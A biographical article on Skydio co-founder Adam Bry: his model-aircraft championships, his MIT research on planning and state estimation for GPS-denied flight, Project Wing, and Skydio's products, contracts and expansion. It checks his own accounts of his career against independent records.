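# Adam Bry: from model aircraft and MIT flight research to chief executive of Skydio

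## Who Adam Bry is, and his career before Skydio

Adam Bry is an American engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Skydio, a California company that makes drones for police forces, electricity companies, the US military and others. According to MIT's *Fireside Chat with Adam Bry SM '12, CEO of Skydio* (2026), the notice for a talk at his old university, Skydio is the largest drone manufacturer in the United States and has delivered more than 60,000 drones to 3,800 organisations. As a teenager, Bry won a national title flying model aeroplanes, and he spent much of his twenties writing software that could do some of the flying for him. This move from pilot to programmer makes his career unusual. He tells this story himself to Congress, universities and podcast audiences, so it is worth checking against records that other people kept.

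The main dates are these:

- **2003:** wins a national championship in radio-control aerobatics.
- **2004:** finishes school at Colorado Academy, and later takes a degree in mechanical engineering at Olin College.
- **2009:** arrives at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a graduate student.
- **2012:** completes a master's degree in aerospace engineering and goes to work on Project Wing, Google's delivery-drone programme.
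- **2014:** founds Skydio with Abraham Bachrach and Matt Donahoe, whom he knew from MIT.
- **2021:** testifies to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on the drone industry, and joins the Drone Advisory Committee of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator.

### Flying by hand and flying by software

A person on the ground steers a remotely piloted drone with a controller. The aircraft may help by holding its height or steadying itself in wind, but the person decides where it goes. In autonomous flight, onboard software chooses the path and follows it, though a person may still set the task. In MIT News' *The autonomous "selfie drone"*, an article on Skydio's first product, Bry compared pilot-assist features to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and his own drone to a driverless car.

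In a podcast interview, published in full in The Singju Post's *Why China Fears Skydio's Rise in AI Drone Technology* (2025), Bry explained that an operator can fly a Skydio drone with joysticks, send it along a series of waypoints, or give it a job such as following a person or mapping a structure. The software has little to decide when the drone flies between waypoints in open sky, but much more when it follows a runner through trees, because it has to find its own way round every trunk.

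A fixed-wing aircraft, or aeroplane, must keep moving forward because its wings hold it up only while air flows over them. A quadcopter has four rotors that push air downwards, and it can hover, move sideways or back away from a wall. If its software can't identify what lies ahead, the quadcopter can stop and look again. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its software must select a turn early enough for the aircraft to make it.

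Most drones find their position by satellite, usually with the Global Positioning System (GPS). In a GPS-denied environment, such as inside a building where walls block the signal or on a battlefield where an enemy is jamming it, a drone has to work out where it is from its own sensors. Bry's work at MIT combined this problem with the difficulty of fixed-wing flight, and ended with a fixed-wing aircraft flying itself through a parking garage.

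### Model aircraft and the national titles

Bry grew up in Denver. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he recalled building balsa aeroplanes powered by rubber bands, first flying by radio control at eight or nine, flying without help at 10 or 11, and entering contests at 13 or 14. His father, whose own parents had not encouraged the hobby, built and flew the models with him. Accounts are clearly imprecise about when he started, though the discrepancy matters little. MIT says he was building things that fly from the age of five, while Bry (2021), in *Statement of Adam Bry*, told Congress that he had begun building and flying radio-controlled aircraft 20 years earlier, which would put the start in his mid-teens.

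The contests he entered are a miniature version of competition aerobatics. The pilot stands on the ground and flies a set sequence of figures inside a marked block of airspace, and judges score how accurately the model traces each one. Bry compared the sport to NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, because the result depends on both the machine and the person controlling it.

Ed Alt, himself a competitor, described in *Radio Control Scale Aerobatics* (2002) how the International Miniature Aerobatic Club (IMAC), which runs one branch of the sport, tests its pilots. Pilots fly two kinds of sequence. The "Known" stays the same all year, so they can practise it for months. They receive the "Unknown" only at the end of a day's flying, as a diagram in Aresti, the standard notation for aerobatic figures, and must fly it first thing the next morning, with only one attempt. They may not rehearse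 it with a model or a simulator, but they may walk through it with a toy aeroplane on a stick or, over dinner, a crossed knife and fork.

At the 2002 national championships, two Unknown flights made up a third of a pilot's total score in the lower classes, and 13 Known flights made up the rest. Judges also scored noise. In the Intermediate class, a very quiet flight earned 30 points, an acceptable one 15 and a noisy one none, so pilots had to manage the throttle as carefully as the other controls.

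A "national champion" in this sport is the champion of one class. The IMAC nationals had four classes, from easiest to hardest: Sportsman, Intermediate, Advanced and Unlimited. The club had added Intermediate only in 2002, because the step from Sportsman to Advanced was too big.

The best independent evidence for Bry's national title is a magazine report from the time. Model Aviation's *Tucson Aerobatic Shootout* (2004), an account of an IMAC-style contest in Arizona, identifies him as the "2003 National champion" and the winner of the Intermediate class. Finalists in that class flew seven Known rounds and three Unknowns over four days, and only the top four reached the last day.

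The report does not specify which championship he had won in 2003, and the United States held two that summer, both in Muncie, Indiana. One was for precision aerobatics, which modellers call "pattern" flying. Henderson (2003), in *Radio Control Aerobatics*, listed the winners of that event's four classes, and Bry was not among them; Kristopher Kovanda won Intermediate. This suggests that Bry won at the other event, the IMAC scale aerobatics nationals, for models that look like full-size aerobatic aircraft. Later biographies call him a champion in "precision aerobatics", which is consistent with an IMAC win because IMAC used the same phrase for its own sequence flying.

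Alt (2003) covered that event in *Scale Aerobatics* and counted eight pilots in Intermediate and ten in Sportsman, but named no winner in either class. Bry most likely won in Intermediate, the class he flew in at Tucson, but he could have won in Sportsman and moved up afterwards.

Alt also harshly criticized how the 2003 championships were run. Two officials were trying to run two flying sites at once, competitors had to judge one another, and some judges in the top class did not understand what they were scoring. He saw little of the Intermediate and Sportsman flying but assumed it had similar problems. Bry therefore won the title against a small field, and perhaps with uneven judging. His win at Tucson may be a better measure of his skill, since Model Aviation reported that nearly everyone there was good enough to place at a local contest.

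The *Adam Bry Biography* that accompanied his 2021 appearance before Congress describes him as a national champion at 16. That is consistent with a title in the summer of 2003, when a pupil in the class of 2004 would normally have been 16 or 17. Bry gave the same age in the 2025 interview, but qualified it with "I think".

The second title is harder to confirm. According to MIT, Bry had won two national championships by the time he was 18. He mentioned "national championships" in the 2025 interview without saying how many, but only one in his 2021 testimony. Henderson (2001), in *Radio Control Scale Aerobatics*, and Noll (2001), in *Radio Control Aerobatics*, named other people as the winners at the two nationals of 2001. For 2002, Bry is not in Alt's list of scale champions or in the account of the pattern event by Henderson (2002), in *Radio Control Aerobatics*. The most likely date is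 the summer of 2004, when Bry would have been 17 or 18. For now, there is a contemporary record of the first title, but the only sources for the second are a speaker's biography and Bry's own recollection.

### From Colorado Academy to MIT

Colorado Academy lists Bry as an alumnus of the class of 2004. He has traced his interest in engineering to high school, particularly to a physics contest in which pupils build a bridge out of popsicle sticks and load it until it breaks. Working out how to make the bridge efficient showed him that calculations on paper could change how a real object behaved.

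He went on to study for a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Olin College, an engineering college in Massachusetts. As an undergraduate he wrote software to control a machine for the first time. The machine, his first robot, was a tractor that drove itself around an orchard.

At MIT he joined the Robust Robotics Group, led by Nicholas Roy, a specialist in drone autonomy. Bachrach, who later became Skydio's chief technology officer, had been there for three years. Donahoe was a student next door at the MIT Media Lab. Bry has often said that the timing was lucky. Computers and sensors had just become light, cheap and powerful enough to use on a hobby aeroplane, and the only established drones were expensive military ones. Bry had a head start because he already knew how to build and fly hobby aeroplanes.

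In his testimony to Congress, Bry described his MIT work as transferring his skills with a transmitter into software. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because nobody can copy a pilot's reflexes into a program. His explanation in the 2025 interview was more modest and more believable. When a person flies a model, he said, "the control system is all in your head", and years of flying had given him a feel for how aircraft respond before he had any formal training. That sort of intuition helps an engineer guess which ideas will work, but only Bry and his colleagues could judge how much it contributed to the algorithms.

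### Project Wing

After finishing at MIT in 2012, Bry and Bachrach went to Google X, Google's division for long-range experimental projects, which was trying to deliver goods by drone through Project Wing. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute seminar notice *Algorithms and challenges in scaling up autonomous flight* gives the most specific description of Bry's job there, listing his work as "the flight algorithms and software". This followed naturally from what he had been doing at MIT. He stayed for about two years.

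His standing in the project is harder to establish because accounts describe it differently. The most modest description is in Skydio's own synopsis of the 2025 interview (Skydio, 2025). The seminar notice gives a day and month but no year. The date fits the calendar for either 2016 or 2021, and the notice's description of Skydio as a "venture backed drone startup" suits 2016 better.

| Account | National titles | Role at Project Wing |
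|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, probably 2016 | "former national champion" | "helped start" it |
| MIT News, at the launch of Skydio's first drone | not mentioned | took a job there |
| Bry, testimony, 2021 | one | "co-founded" it |
| *Adam Bry Biography*, 2021 | one, at 16 | "co-founded" it |
| Skydio, December 2025 | not mentioned | "early team member" |
| MIT, March 2026 | two by the age of 18 | "co-founded" it |

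The wording goes from "helped start" up to "co-founded", back down to "early team member" and up again within a few months. This is more likely because different people drafted the texts for different occasions than because Bry steadily inflated his role. But few of the texts are independent of him. Witnesses and visiting speakers normally provide their own biographies, so the congressional and university versions almost certainly came from Bry or his staff. The Skydio synopsis is on the company's website, though the podcast's producers may have written it.

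The MIT News article is the closest thing to an outside account because a reporter wrote it, though MIT is Bry's old university and he was the main person quoted. According to the article, he and Bachrach "took jobs in industry" and joined Project Wing a couple of years before Google chose Roy to run it. In the 2025 interview, Bry instead said that he, Bachrach and their adviser had moved to California together in about 2012 to start the programme.

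The disagreement about when Roy joined affects what "co-founded" could mean. If all three arrived together at the beginning, Bry helped start Project Wing as a recent graduate alongside a much more senior professor. If Roy came later, the two younger men look more like early recruits to something Google had already set up. In neither case would Bry have been in charge. The word is also imprecise inside a large company, where a new project has no articles of incorporation to list its founders and several people can call themselves co-founders in good faith.

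"Early team member" fits every account of Bry's role. "Helped start" is plausible if he remembers the move to California correctly. "Co-founded" appears only in his testimony and in biographies that he or his staff probably supplied.

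## Research at MIT: planning and flying without GPS

Around the time Bry arrived at MIT, Nicholas Roy's Robust Robotics Group already had hovering aircraft that could find their own way indoors. *Autonomous flight in unstructured and unknown indoor environments* (Bachrach, 2009) described a system that let a small drone explore and map an unfamiliar indoor space. According to MIT News' *Autonomous robotic plane flies indoors* (2012), a team from the group also won a contest for autonomous helicopters. The group then took on the harder problem of flying an aeroplane indoors.

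Roy gave MIT News two reasons for the switch. An aeroplane was "a more complicated and interesting problem", and it could stay up much longer, because a helicopter needs a lot of power just to stay in the air. But an aeroplane can't hover while its software works out where it is. At 10 metres per second, it travels a metre every tenth of a second.

The software has to plan a path, follow it, and do state estimation, which is calculating the aircraft's position, orientation and motion from noisy sensor readings. These tasks depend on each other because the path affects what the sensors can detect. The group's aeroplane carried a laser rangefinder that measured distances in a single plane. When the aeroplane banked steeply to turn, the measurement plane tilted with it, and the readings could become much less useful for finding the aeroplane's position.

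Bry was the lead author of the group's papers on both tasks. He wrote the planning paper with Roy and the state-estimation paper with Roy and Bachrach. Mark Drela, an MIT professor of aeronautics, advised him on the aircraft's design. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, supported both papers.

### Planning with belief trees

In *Rapidly-exploring Random Belief Trees for Motion Planning Under Uncertainty*, Bry and Roy (2011) present a method for choosing a path that accounts for how well the aircraft will be able to locate itself along the way. The method plans with beliefs instead of exact positions. A belief is a probability distribution over the aircraft's possible states, or roughly a best guess together with how uncertain that guess is.

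They started from a standard method called the rapidly-exploring random tree. The software picks a random point, finds the nearest point it has already reached, and tries to steer from there towards the new one. After thousands of repetitions, a tree of possible paths spreads through the space. Emilio Frazzoli's laboratory at MIT had extended the idea by linking each new point to all the existing points within a certain distance, which turns the tree into a network. As the number of samples grows without limit, the network comes to contain every path the steering method can produce. However, these algorithms assumed that a vehicle follows its planned path exactly.

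Bry and Roy kept the network but attached a controller to each link, to pull the aircraft back towards the planned path when it strays. Their software then predicts how far the aircraft could be from the path at each step. This distance has two parts:

- **Σ (sigma)**, the estimation error, describes how far the aircraft's true state may be from its estimated state.
- **Λ (lambda)**, the spread of the estimate itself, describes how far the estimated state may be from the planned path.

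Several earlier planners had used only Σ. They assumed that the estimate would always lie on the planned path, which is reasonable for a slow vehicle that can correct its course almost at once. But if a measurement shows that an aeroplane is a metre too far left, the aeroplane needs time to get back. During planning, the software can predict how accurate a future measurement will be, but not whether it will show the aeroplane to be left or right of the path, so Λ covers all these possibilities.

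The calculation uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction with a measurement. At each step, the planner computes:

- Error before the measurement: Σ̄ = AΣAᵀ + Q
- Weight given to the measurement: L = Σ̄Cᵀ(CΣ̄Cᵀ + R)⁻¹
- Error after the measurement: Σ = Σ̄ − LCΣ̄
- Spread of the estimate: Λ = (A − BK)Λ(A − BK)ᵀ + LCΣ̄

On the right-hand side, Σ in the top line and Λ in the bottom line are the values from the previous step. A describes how a deviation carries over from one step to the next, B the effect of the controls, K the strength of the controller's feedback, and C what the sensors measure. Q is the random disturbance to the motion, and R is the noise in the sensors. The term LCΣ̄ appears in the last two lines, so a measurement adds to Λ the same amount it subtracts from Σ. The total spread around the planned path is Σ + Λ.

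In a one-dimensional example, A, B and C are all 1, Σ starts at 1 and Λ at 0, the process noise Q is 1, the measurement noise R is 2 and the feedback gain K is 0.5. On the first step, the process noise raises Σ from 1 to 2. The measurement gets a weight of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, which cuts Σ back to 1 and raises Λ to 1. On the second step, Σ again grows to 2 and falls back to 1. The controller cuts the old Λ to a quarter and the measurement adds 1, so the new Λ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

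| Step | Σ with measurements | Λ with measurements | Total with measurements | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 11 |

After one step, the totals are the same with or without measurements, because the controller hasn't yet used the measurement. A planner that used only Σ would put the spread at 1, half its real value. The benefit of measuring appears on the second step and keeps growing, because the total without measurements rises by 1 every step while the total with them levels off.

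Suppose there is a wall three units to one side of the path. The chance of ending up beyond the wall is about 4.2% after a two-step route without measurements and about 2.5% after a ten-step route with them. A longer route past useful landmarks can therefore be safer than a short route without them.

The planner rejects a path if the probability of collision at any step exceeds a limit that the user sets. To save time, Bry and Roy replaced the exact calculation of this probability with a more conservative check of whether an ellipse drawn around the likely positions touched an obstacle. The limit applies to each step separately, so the total risk over a long flight can exceed it.

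The belief-tree planner can keep several beliefs at the same point, whereas an ordinary route planner can keep only the lowest-cost path to each point. It needs them because a higher-cost path may give the aircraft a better estimate of its position, which would let it take a narrow gap later on. The planner discards a belief only if another at the same point has lower Σ, lower Λ and lower cost. Bry and Roy proved that a belief that starts out less uncertain than another stays that way if both follow the same path, so this pruning never discards the best route. They also added a small tolerance to the comparison, without which the planner could endlessly extend a path that circles near a good landmark and slightly reduces uncertainty on each lap.

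As the number of samples goes to infinity, the method provably converges to the optimal path that stays within the collision limit. The most restrictive of the proof's assumptions, according to the authors, is that the aircraft and its sensors behave exactly like the linear equations above for small deviations from the path. No real aeroplane does, but they argued that the approximation is reasonable because the controller keeps the aircraft close to the path.

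In their first simulation, a simple robot could measure its position only in a strip at the bottom of the map, away from the goal. Going straight to the goal carried a high risk of collision. An ordinary random tree with the same collision limit found no route, because it connected each new point near the goal to a nearby path that had never visited the strip. The belief tree found a path that went down into the strip and then passed safely between the obstacles, and it kept improving that path over 10,000 iterations.

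Another simulation used a vehicle more like an aeroplane, which moved forward, steered by turning, and located itself from the corners of obstacles. The planner chose a path that turned alongside the obstacles and gave the vehicle time to measure its position and settle back on course before passing them. These results support the theory, but Bry and Roy had not yet tried the planner on an aircraft, and they expected to need shortcuts to make it fast enough for that.

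### Combining two filters

The planner assumes that the aircraft can estimate its state during the flight. *State Estimation for Aggressive Flight in GPS-Denied Environments Using Onboard Sensing* (Bry, Bachrach and Roy, 2012) presents a way to do this. The state consists of position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, which take three numbers each, for a total of 12. MIT News gave the total as 15 because it also counted acceleration.

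The aeroplane carried gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration. A computer can add up their readings to track the aircraft's movement, but the errors also accumulate. For example, if the estimate of the aircraft's tilt is slightly wrong, the software counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration, and the estimated position drifts. The software corrected this drift by comparing distances measured by the laser rangefinder with a three-dimensional map.

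A Kalman filter handles gyroscope and accelerometer readings well because the equations of motion are close to linear over short intervals. Laser readings can change much more abruptly. If the aircraft moves a few centimetres, a beam that was hitting a pillar may miss it and hit a wall 10 metres behind. To use laser readings directly, a Kalman filter needs other software to pick out features such as corners and match them to the map. Bry and colleagues considered this approach error-prone and suitable only for places with the right kind of structure.

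A particle filter avoids the problem by testing many guesses, called particles. For each guess, it calculates where the laser beams would have landed on the map, then gives more weight to the guesses that fit the actual readings. This works well for a robot on a flat floor, which has only a position and a heading to estimate. For an aircraft, the guesses have to cover many more combinations of values, which takes too many particles for a small onboard computer.

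The solution was to use particles only for the values that the laser could measure directly. Each update worked like this:

1. The Kalman filter predicted the full state from the gyroscopes and accelerometers.
2. The software drew particles from that prediction, but only for the aircraft's position, or its position and heading.
3. It compared the laser scan with the map for each particle and combined the best-fitting ones into a new estimate.
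4. It calculated what simple measurement would have caused a Kalman filter to make the same correction.
5. It gave that "pseudo-measurement" to the Kalman filter, which updated everything else.

In the fourth step, the software converts the particles' result into an equivalent measurement for the Kalman filter. Suppose the particles reduce the variance of one coordinate from 4 to 1. A direct measurement with noise R = 1/(1/1 − 1/4) = 4/3 would have produced the same reduction, so the software passes the filter a measurement with that noise. The filter can then correct values that the laser never measured, because it tracks how errors are correlated. For instance, if the aircraft has drifted further left than predicted, its estimated tilt was probably wrong as well.

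To test accuracy, the researchers swung the sensors by hand at up to 9 metres per second and 360 degrees per second in a studio where cameras recorded their true motion. With 100 particles, the combined filter was about as accurate as a particle filter over the full state with 2,000. Bry and colleagues reported that the full-state filter could not have run in real time on the aircraft's computer.

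They also measured the gyroscopes' noise by letting the software predict the motion for up to 20 seconds without corrections and seeing how far the prediction drifted. The noise was about 0.35 degrees per second, compared with the manufacturer's figure of 0.2. The difference matters because a planner that underestimates the noise will accept paths that run too close to obstacles.

The flights in this paper took place in an indoor space of about 12 by 20 metres, which the aeroplane, flying at 6 to 10 metres per second, could cross lengthwise in two or three seconds. A person flew it, and the software only estimated its state. The researchers had no independent record of the aeroplane's true position, so they judged the estimates by using them to assemble the laser readings into a picture of the room, which came out accurately. They had not yet connected the estimator to the planner and the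 controls.

### The garage flights

Later in 2012, the aeroplane flew itself through the parking garage under MIT's Stata Center. The group had built it from scratch, so Bry's experience with model aircraft was useful. He said of Drela, "He's a guy who can design you a complete airplane in 10 minutes." The aeroplane's wings were unusually short and broad, which let it fly slowly and turn tightly while still carrying its electronics.

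Slice of MIT's *Heads Up! It's An Autonomous Airplane That Flies Indoors* (2012) reported that the aeroplane weighed a little over four pounds, had a wingspan of about six and a half feet (two metres), and carried roughly the computing power of a netbook, a small, cheap laptop. The article put its average speed at 22 miles per hour and the distance it covered at more than three miles, which is at least eight minutes of flying. It avoided columns, cars and the ceiling, which New Atlas reported was only 2.5 metres high in places. Because an aeroplane has to bank to turn, a steep turn with that wingspan left very little room above or below.

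The main limit was that the researchers had given the aeroplane an accurate digital map of the garage. It had to find its position on the map, but it did not have to discover where the pillars were. The helicopters in the contests had a harder task in this respect, because they had to build their maps as they flew. A PC World passage that Slice of MIT reprinted described the aeroplane as avoiding obstacles it came across "on the fly". This is misleading, because the published method was for flight in known surroundings, and nothing in it shows that the aeroplane could have avoided an obstacle missing from the map, such as a newly parked van.

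The flights are also better evidence for the state estimation than for the belief trees. MIT News said that the aeroplane was running the state-estimation algorithm, but did not say that it had used a belief tree to choose its route through the garage. To fly fast for three miles without hitting the pillars, the aeroplane needed good position estimates nearly all the time. Paul Newman, who led a robotics group at the University of Oxford, told MIT News, "Not many groups can pull it all together on a single platform."

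Roy and Bry wanted the aeroplane to build its own map next, and Roy thought adding cameras would help. Bry expected "significant challenges" but thought it was possible. Skydio's drones would later navigate by camera.

### The thesis and the quadcopter papers

Bry (2012) combined the planning and estimation work in his master's thesis, *Control, estimation, and planning algorithms for aggressive flight using onboard sensing*. He now estimated the reduction in particles at a factor of 25, up from 20. As before, he tested the planner in simulation and the estimator in real flights.

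The thesis also added a way to draw paths that an aeroplane can follow. A simple planner joins straight lines to circular arcs, forming a Dubins path. At each join, an aeroplane would have to go from level flight to a full bank instantly. Bry used a polynomial to shift the path sideways by a small, smoothly changing amount, so that the heading, roll angle and roll rate changed without jumps. The calculation was quick enough for the belief-tree planner to repeat every time it tried a new link.

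Bry then left for Google. According to MIT News' *UAVs learn to fly solo*, Roy took a sabbatical position at Google X in 2012 to help launch Project Wing. This supports Bry's recollection that he, Bachrach and their adviser went there at about the same time.

Bry continued to publish with the MIT group. *Polynomial Trajectory Planning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight in Dense Indoor Environments* (Richter, Bry and Roy, 2016), which they had presented in 2013, applied polynomials to path planning for quadcopters. Quadcopters have a mathematical property called differential flatness, which lets software calculate the tilt and rotor thrust needed to follow a smooth curve for the aircraft's position and heading over time. The planner can therefore work on the shape of the curve without simulating the whole aircraft for every possible path.

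Their method optimised all the pieces of the curve together. It also calculated how long the quadcopter should spend on each piece, based on a single setting for how aggressively to fly and within the limits of the motors. The quadcopter flew through cluttered indoor spaces at up to 8 metres per second. Planning was much faster, but Richter and colleagues gave up the guarantee that the software would eventually find the best possible path, one of the main attractions of the belief tree. This was a sensible choice, because a guarantee that holds only after infinitely many samples is of limited use in flight.

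Achtelik, Burri and colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, released trajectory software for small drones and described it as "largely based on" this work.

*Aggressive flight of fixed-wing and quadrotor aircraft in dense indoor environments* (2015), a journal article Bry co-wrote with Bachrach, Richter and Roy, is the fullest account of the research. It combined the quadcopter method, the smoothed paths for aeroplanes and the hybrid filter, and reported speeds of up to 8 metres per second for the quadcopter and 11 for the aeroplane. Both aircraft still flew in places the researchers had mapped beforehand.

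## Skydio's record: products, customers, setbacks and ownership

Bry, Bachrach and Donahoe founded Skydio in 2014 to build a drone for the public, with Bry as chief executive and Bachrach in charge of technology. The drone had to fly without the ready-made maps used at MIT, because nobody could survey every wood and ski slope where a customer might use it. Donahoe's part in the early work is less well documented.

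### The founding and the R1

According to MIT News, the founders spent the first year in the basement of Bachrach's father's house, doing yard work instead of paying rent. They made their first prototype from a quadcopter frame, a media-centre computer and a USB camera, and held it together with duct tape. Bry called it "pretty ugly", but it helped them raise $3 million in 2015. They raised more than $70 million in later rounds before their first product went on sale.

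Soon after Skydio was founded, it received an acquisition offer from DJI, the Chinese company that came to dominate the market for small drones. Skydio's notes to a podcast interview with Bry date the offer to 2014 (Skydio, 2026). Bry and his co-founders turned it down.

In 2018 Skydio released the R1, a quadcopter that followed and filmed a person, for about $2,500. It could fly for up to about 16 minutes on one battery. It had 13 cameras, 12 for navigation and one for filming, and an onboard Nvidia computer to process their images.

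Unlike the laser on the MIT aeroplane, a camera doesn't measure distance. Software can calculate it by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions, because near objects shift more between the pictures than far ones. If two cameras are a distance b apart, their focal length is f pixels, and an object shifts by d pixels, its distance is:

Z = fb/d

If f is 500 pixels and b is 10 centimetres (round numbers for illustration, not the R1's specifications), a tree 5 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If the software misjudges that shift by one pixel, it places the tree at 4.5 or 5.6 metres, which is accurate enough to steer round it. A tree 25 metres away shifts by only 2 pixels, and the same error places it at 17 or 50 metres. A drone that navigates this way has a three-dimensional map that is accurate only close to the drone, so it has to keep updating the map as it moves.

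The R1 also had to keep following the same person, so a deep neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from many examples, identified each person in view by features such as clothing and size. The motion planner then predicted where the subject would go next. A person running at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in half a second, so a drone that aimed for the runner's last position would always be late. The planner looked for a path that kept the subject in the picture, gave smooth video and avoided obstacles, and the control software flew the drone along it. In autonomous flight the R1 stayed 3 to 9 metres from its subject. If the user ignored a low-battery warning, the drone found a flat place and landed.

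Bry told MIT News that the foundation of the technology, and the recipe for combining its parts, "all started at MIT". This is fair for state estimation, smooth path planning and even onboard mapping, which Bachrach's indoor helicopters had done with lasers. But Bry's MIT papers did not cover recognising a person or predicting what that person would do, and moving from lasers indoors to cameras outdoors was a large step. The engineers Skydio hired from Google, Apple, Tesla and elsewhere presumably deserve much of the credit for that step.

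### From athletes to soldiers

The first buyers were mostly athletes and outdoor enthusiasts. Mikel Thomas, an Olympic hurdler from Trinidad and Tobago, used an R1 to study his form. Bry was already talking about using drones to inspect power lines and commercial buildings, jobs he said they could not do reliably while a person had to fly them.

Skydio's second product, the Skydio 2, was still for consumers. Released in October 2019, it cost less than $1,000, well under half the price of the R1. It had six navigation cameras instead of the R1's 12 but avoided obstacles better, and it flew for 23 minutes. Jim Fisher, who reviewed it for PCMag in 2021, thought it almost impossible to crash but criticised the picture quality and the radio range, which became a recurring complaint about Skydio's drones.

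In July 2020 Skydio announced the X2, for military and corporate customers. It kept the navigation software and six-camera arrangement that the company had developed to film people such as joggers. It also had folding arms, a thermal camera and a longer flight time of 35 minutes.

The US Army became the most important of these customers. Its Short Range Reconnaissance programme buys small drones that a platoon can carry in a rucksack and use to see over a hill or round a building. In February 2022 Skydio won the production contract for the programme's first stage, worth $20.2 million in the first year and up to $99.8 million over five years. The Army called its version of the X2 the RQ-28A.

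Skydio left the consumer market in August 2023 to focus on military, police and industrial customers. In September it announced the X10, which has a zoom camera that can read a number plate from 800 feet (about 240 metres), a thermal camera with four times as many pixels as the X2's, and a feature called NightSense for autonomous flight in the dark, where ordinary navigation cameras don't work. DroneXL (2026) put its price at $16,000 to $25,000, so one X10 brings in as much revenue as 16 to 25 of the old consumer drones. The X10 also costs more to make, but the difference in revenue helps explain why Bry left the market he had started in.

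### Drone as first responder

Police forces became the other large group of customers, mainly through "drone as first responder" programmes. According to IMPO's *Axon and Skydio Partner to Deliver Scalable Drone Offering for Public Safety*, an agency sends a remotely piloted drone to an emergency call, where it often arrives before ground units and gives them a view of the scene. The drone waits in a docking station that recharges it, so nobody has to drive it to the incident.

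Skydio developed this business with Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, which had invested in Skydio in 2023. The two companies launched a joint package in June 2024. According to DroneXL (2024), Skydio supplied the drones, docks and flight software, and Axon supplied the systems that carry live video to a police control room and store it as evidence. The package also included a system from the airspace-security company Dedrone that tracked nearby aircraft, so police could fly a drone beyond the operator's sight without posting people along the route to watch the sky.

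IMPO described the drones in such programmes as "remotely piloted", while DroneXL listed Skydio's as "autonomous". Both descriptions can be right, because a person decides which call the drone attends and watches the video, while the software keeps the aircraft stable and away from buildings.

### Ukraine, batteries and a lost contract

In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, in *How American Drones Failed to Turn the Tide in Ukraine*, that Russian electronic warfare had caused Skydio's drones in Ukraine to fly off course and disappear. It said the drones also fell short of their advertised range and could carry little compared with cheaper Chinese models. Bry told the newspaper that American drones of every kind had a poor reputation in Ukraine, and that Skydio's had not been very successful at the front.

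The founders' expertise in flying without GPS didn't prevent these failures, partly because Russian forces jam the radio link to the operator as well as the satellite signal. Software can bring a drone home without the link, but it can't deliver live video to a soldier. Navigating by camera is also harder high above a battlefield than close to trees. From 100 metres up, a point on the ground would shift by only half a pixel between the images from the two cameras in the earlier example. The software can instead follow features on the ground from one frame to the next, but this works badly over snow or bare fields, or in the dark.

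Skydio's staff went to Ukraine repeatedly to find out what had gone wrong. The company's redesigned drone, the X10, could switch radio frequency when jammed and navigate better at altitude without GPS. Skydio had announced the X10 seven months before the newspaper's report, so the redesign responded to experience at the front rather than to the bad publicity. Complaints continued, as some users found that the X10 also fell short of its advertised range, both in combat and in search and rescue.

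Skydio's next setback came in October 2024, when China imposed sanctions on it after fire departments in Taiwan received approval to use its drones. The sanctions forbade Chinese companies to do business with Skydio, which assembled its drones in California but still depended on China for batteries. Bry told customers that each new drone would come with only one battery and that he did not expect new suppliers until the spring of 2025. He presented the sanctions as proof that the Chinese government would use supply chains as a weapon. They also showed that Skydio had left itself vulnerable by buying an essential part from China while selling its drones as a secure alternative to Chinese ones. In March 2025 China added the company to an export control list, which barred sales to it of goods with both civilian and military uses.

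In November 2024 Skydio also lost the next stage of the Short Range Reconnaissance programme. It had entered the X10D, the military version of the X10, but the Army chose the Black Widow, made by Red Cat Holdings. This was a serious loss for a company that did more than half its business with military customers. Skydio still raised another $170 million that month, and by April 2026 it was advertising a $50 million Army contract for 3,000 drones, or just under $17,000 each.

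### The 2026 expansion

On 23 April 2026 Skydio announced that it had raised $110 million at a $4.4 billion valuation. In the company's post *Strong Business, Bigger Mission, New Capital*, Bry argued that the round's most significant feature was "how little we are raising". He wrote that the business had revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars a year and was paying for more and more of its own growth. Revenue in 2023 had been about $100 million.

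A day later, at a press conference with police in Fairfax County, Virginia, Bry announced a plan to invest $3.5 billion in the United States over five years. Skydio expected the plan to create more than 2,000 jobs at the company and 3,000 at its suppliers, and to send more than $1 billion to American suppliers. The supplier spending addresses the weakness that the battery shortage had exposed. The Washington Examiner's *AI drone company Skydio announces $3.5 billion investment in US manufacturing* (2026) reported that Bry also promised to "5x the size of our own factory".

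The plan is very large for a company of this size. The existing factory, in Hayward, California, had 80,000 square feet and the company had about 900 employees, according to Sourcery's *Skydio Commits $3.5B to U.S. Drone Manufacturing*. Multiplying the floor space by five would bring it to 400,000 square feet, and adding 2,000 jobs would more than triple the staff. Spread evenly, $3.5 billion is $700 million a year, which may be more than Skydio's annual revenue when Bry announced the plan. The plan is so far a statement of intent, and the company could carry it out only by growing very fast or raising a lot more money.

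Sourcery reported that Skydio's customers outside defence were making more than 2,000 flights a day, almost four times as many as a year earlier. According to IMPO's *Drone Maker Pledges $3.5B to Expand U.S. Manufacturing*, Skydio says it makes more drones with both civilian and military uses than any other company outside China.

The comparison leaves out the Chinese manufacturers, which matter most. Bry said in the announcement that American companies "can compete and win in the civilian drone market". DroneXL was more sceptical, pointing out that DJI's comparable thermal-camera drone, the Matrice 4TD, sells for a fraction of the X10's price, and that many public agencies pay the difference because government restrictions prevent them from buying Chinese drones. Skydio's sales to those agencies therefore don't show that it would win in an open market.

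The company was also expanding its range beyond the X10 with an indoor drone, the R10, and its first fixed-wing aircraft, the F10 Lightrunner. Bry had flown fixed-wing aircraft as a teenager and programmed them at MIT. The F10 appeals to customers because it can fly for longer, the same advantage that had drawn Roy to aeroplanes.

### Axon's investment

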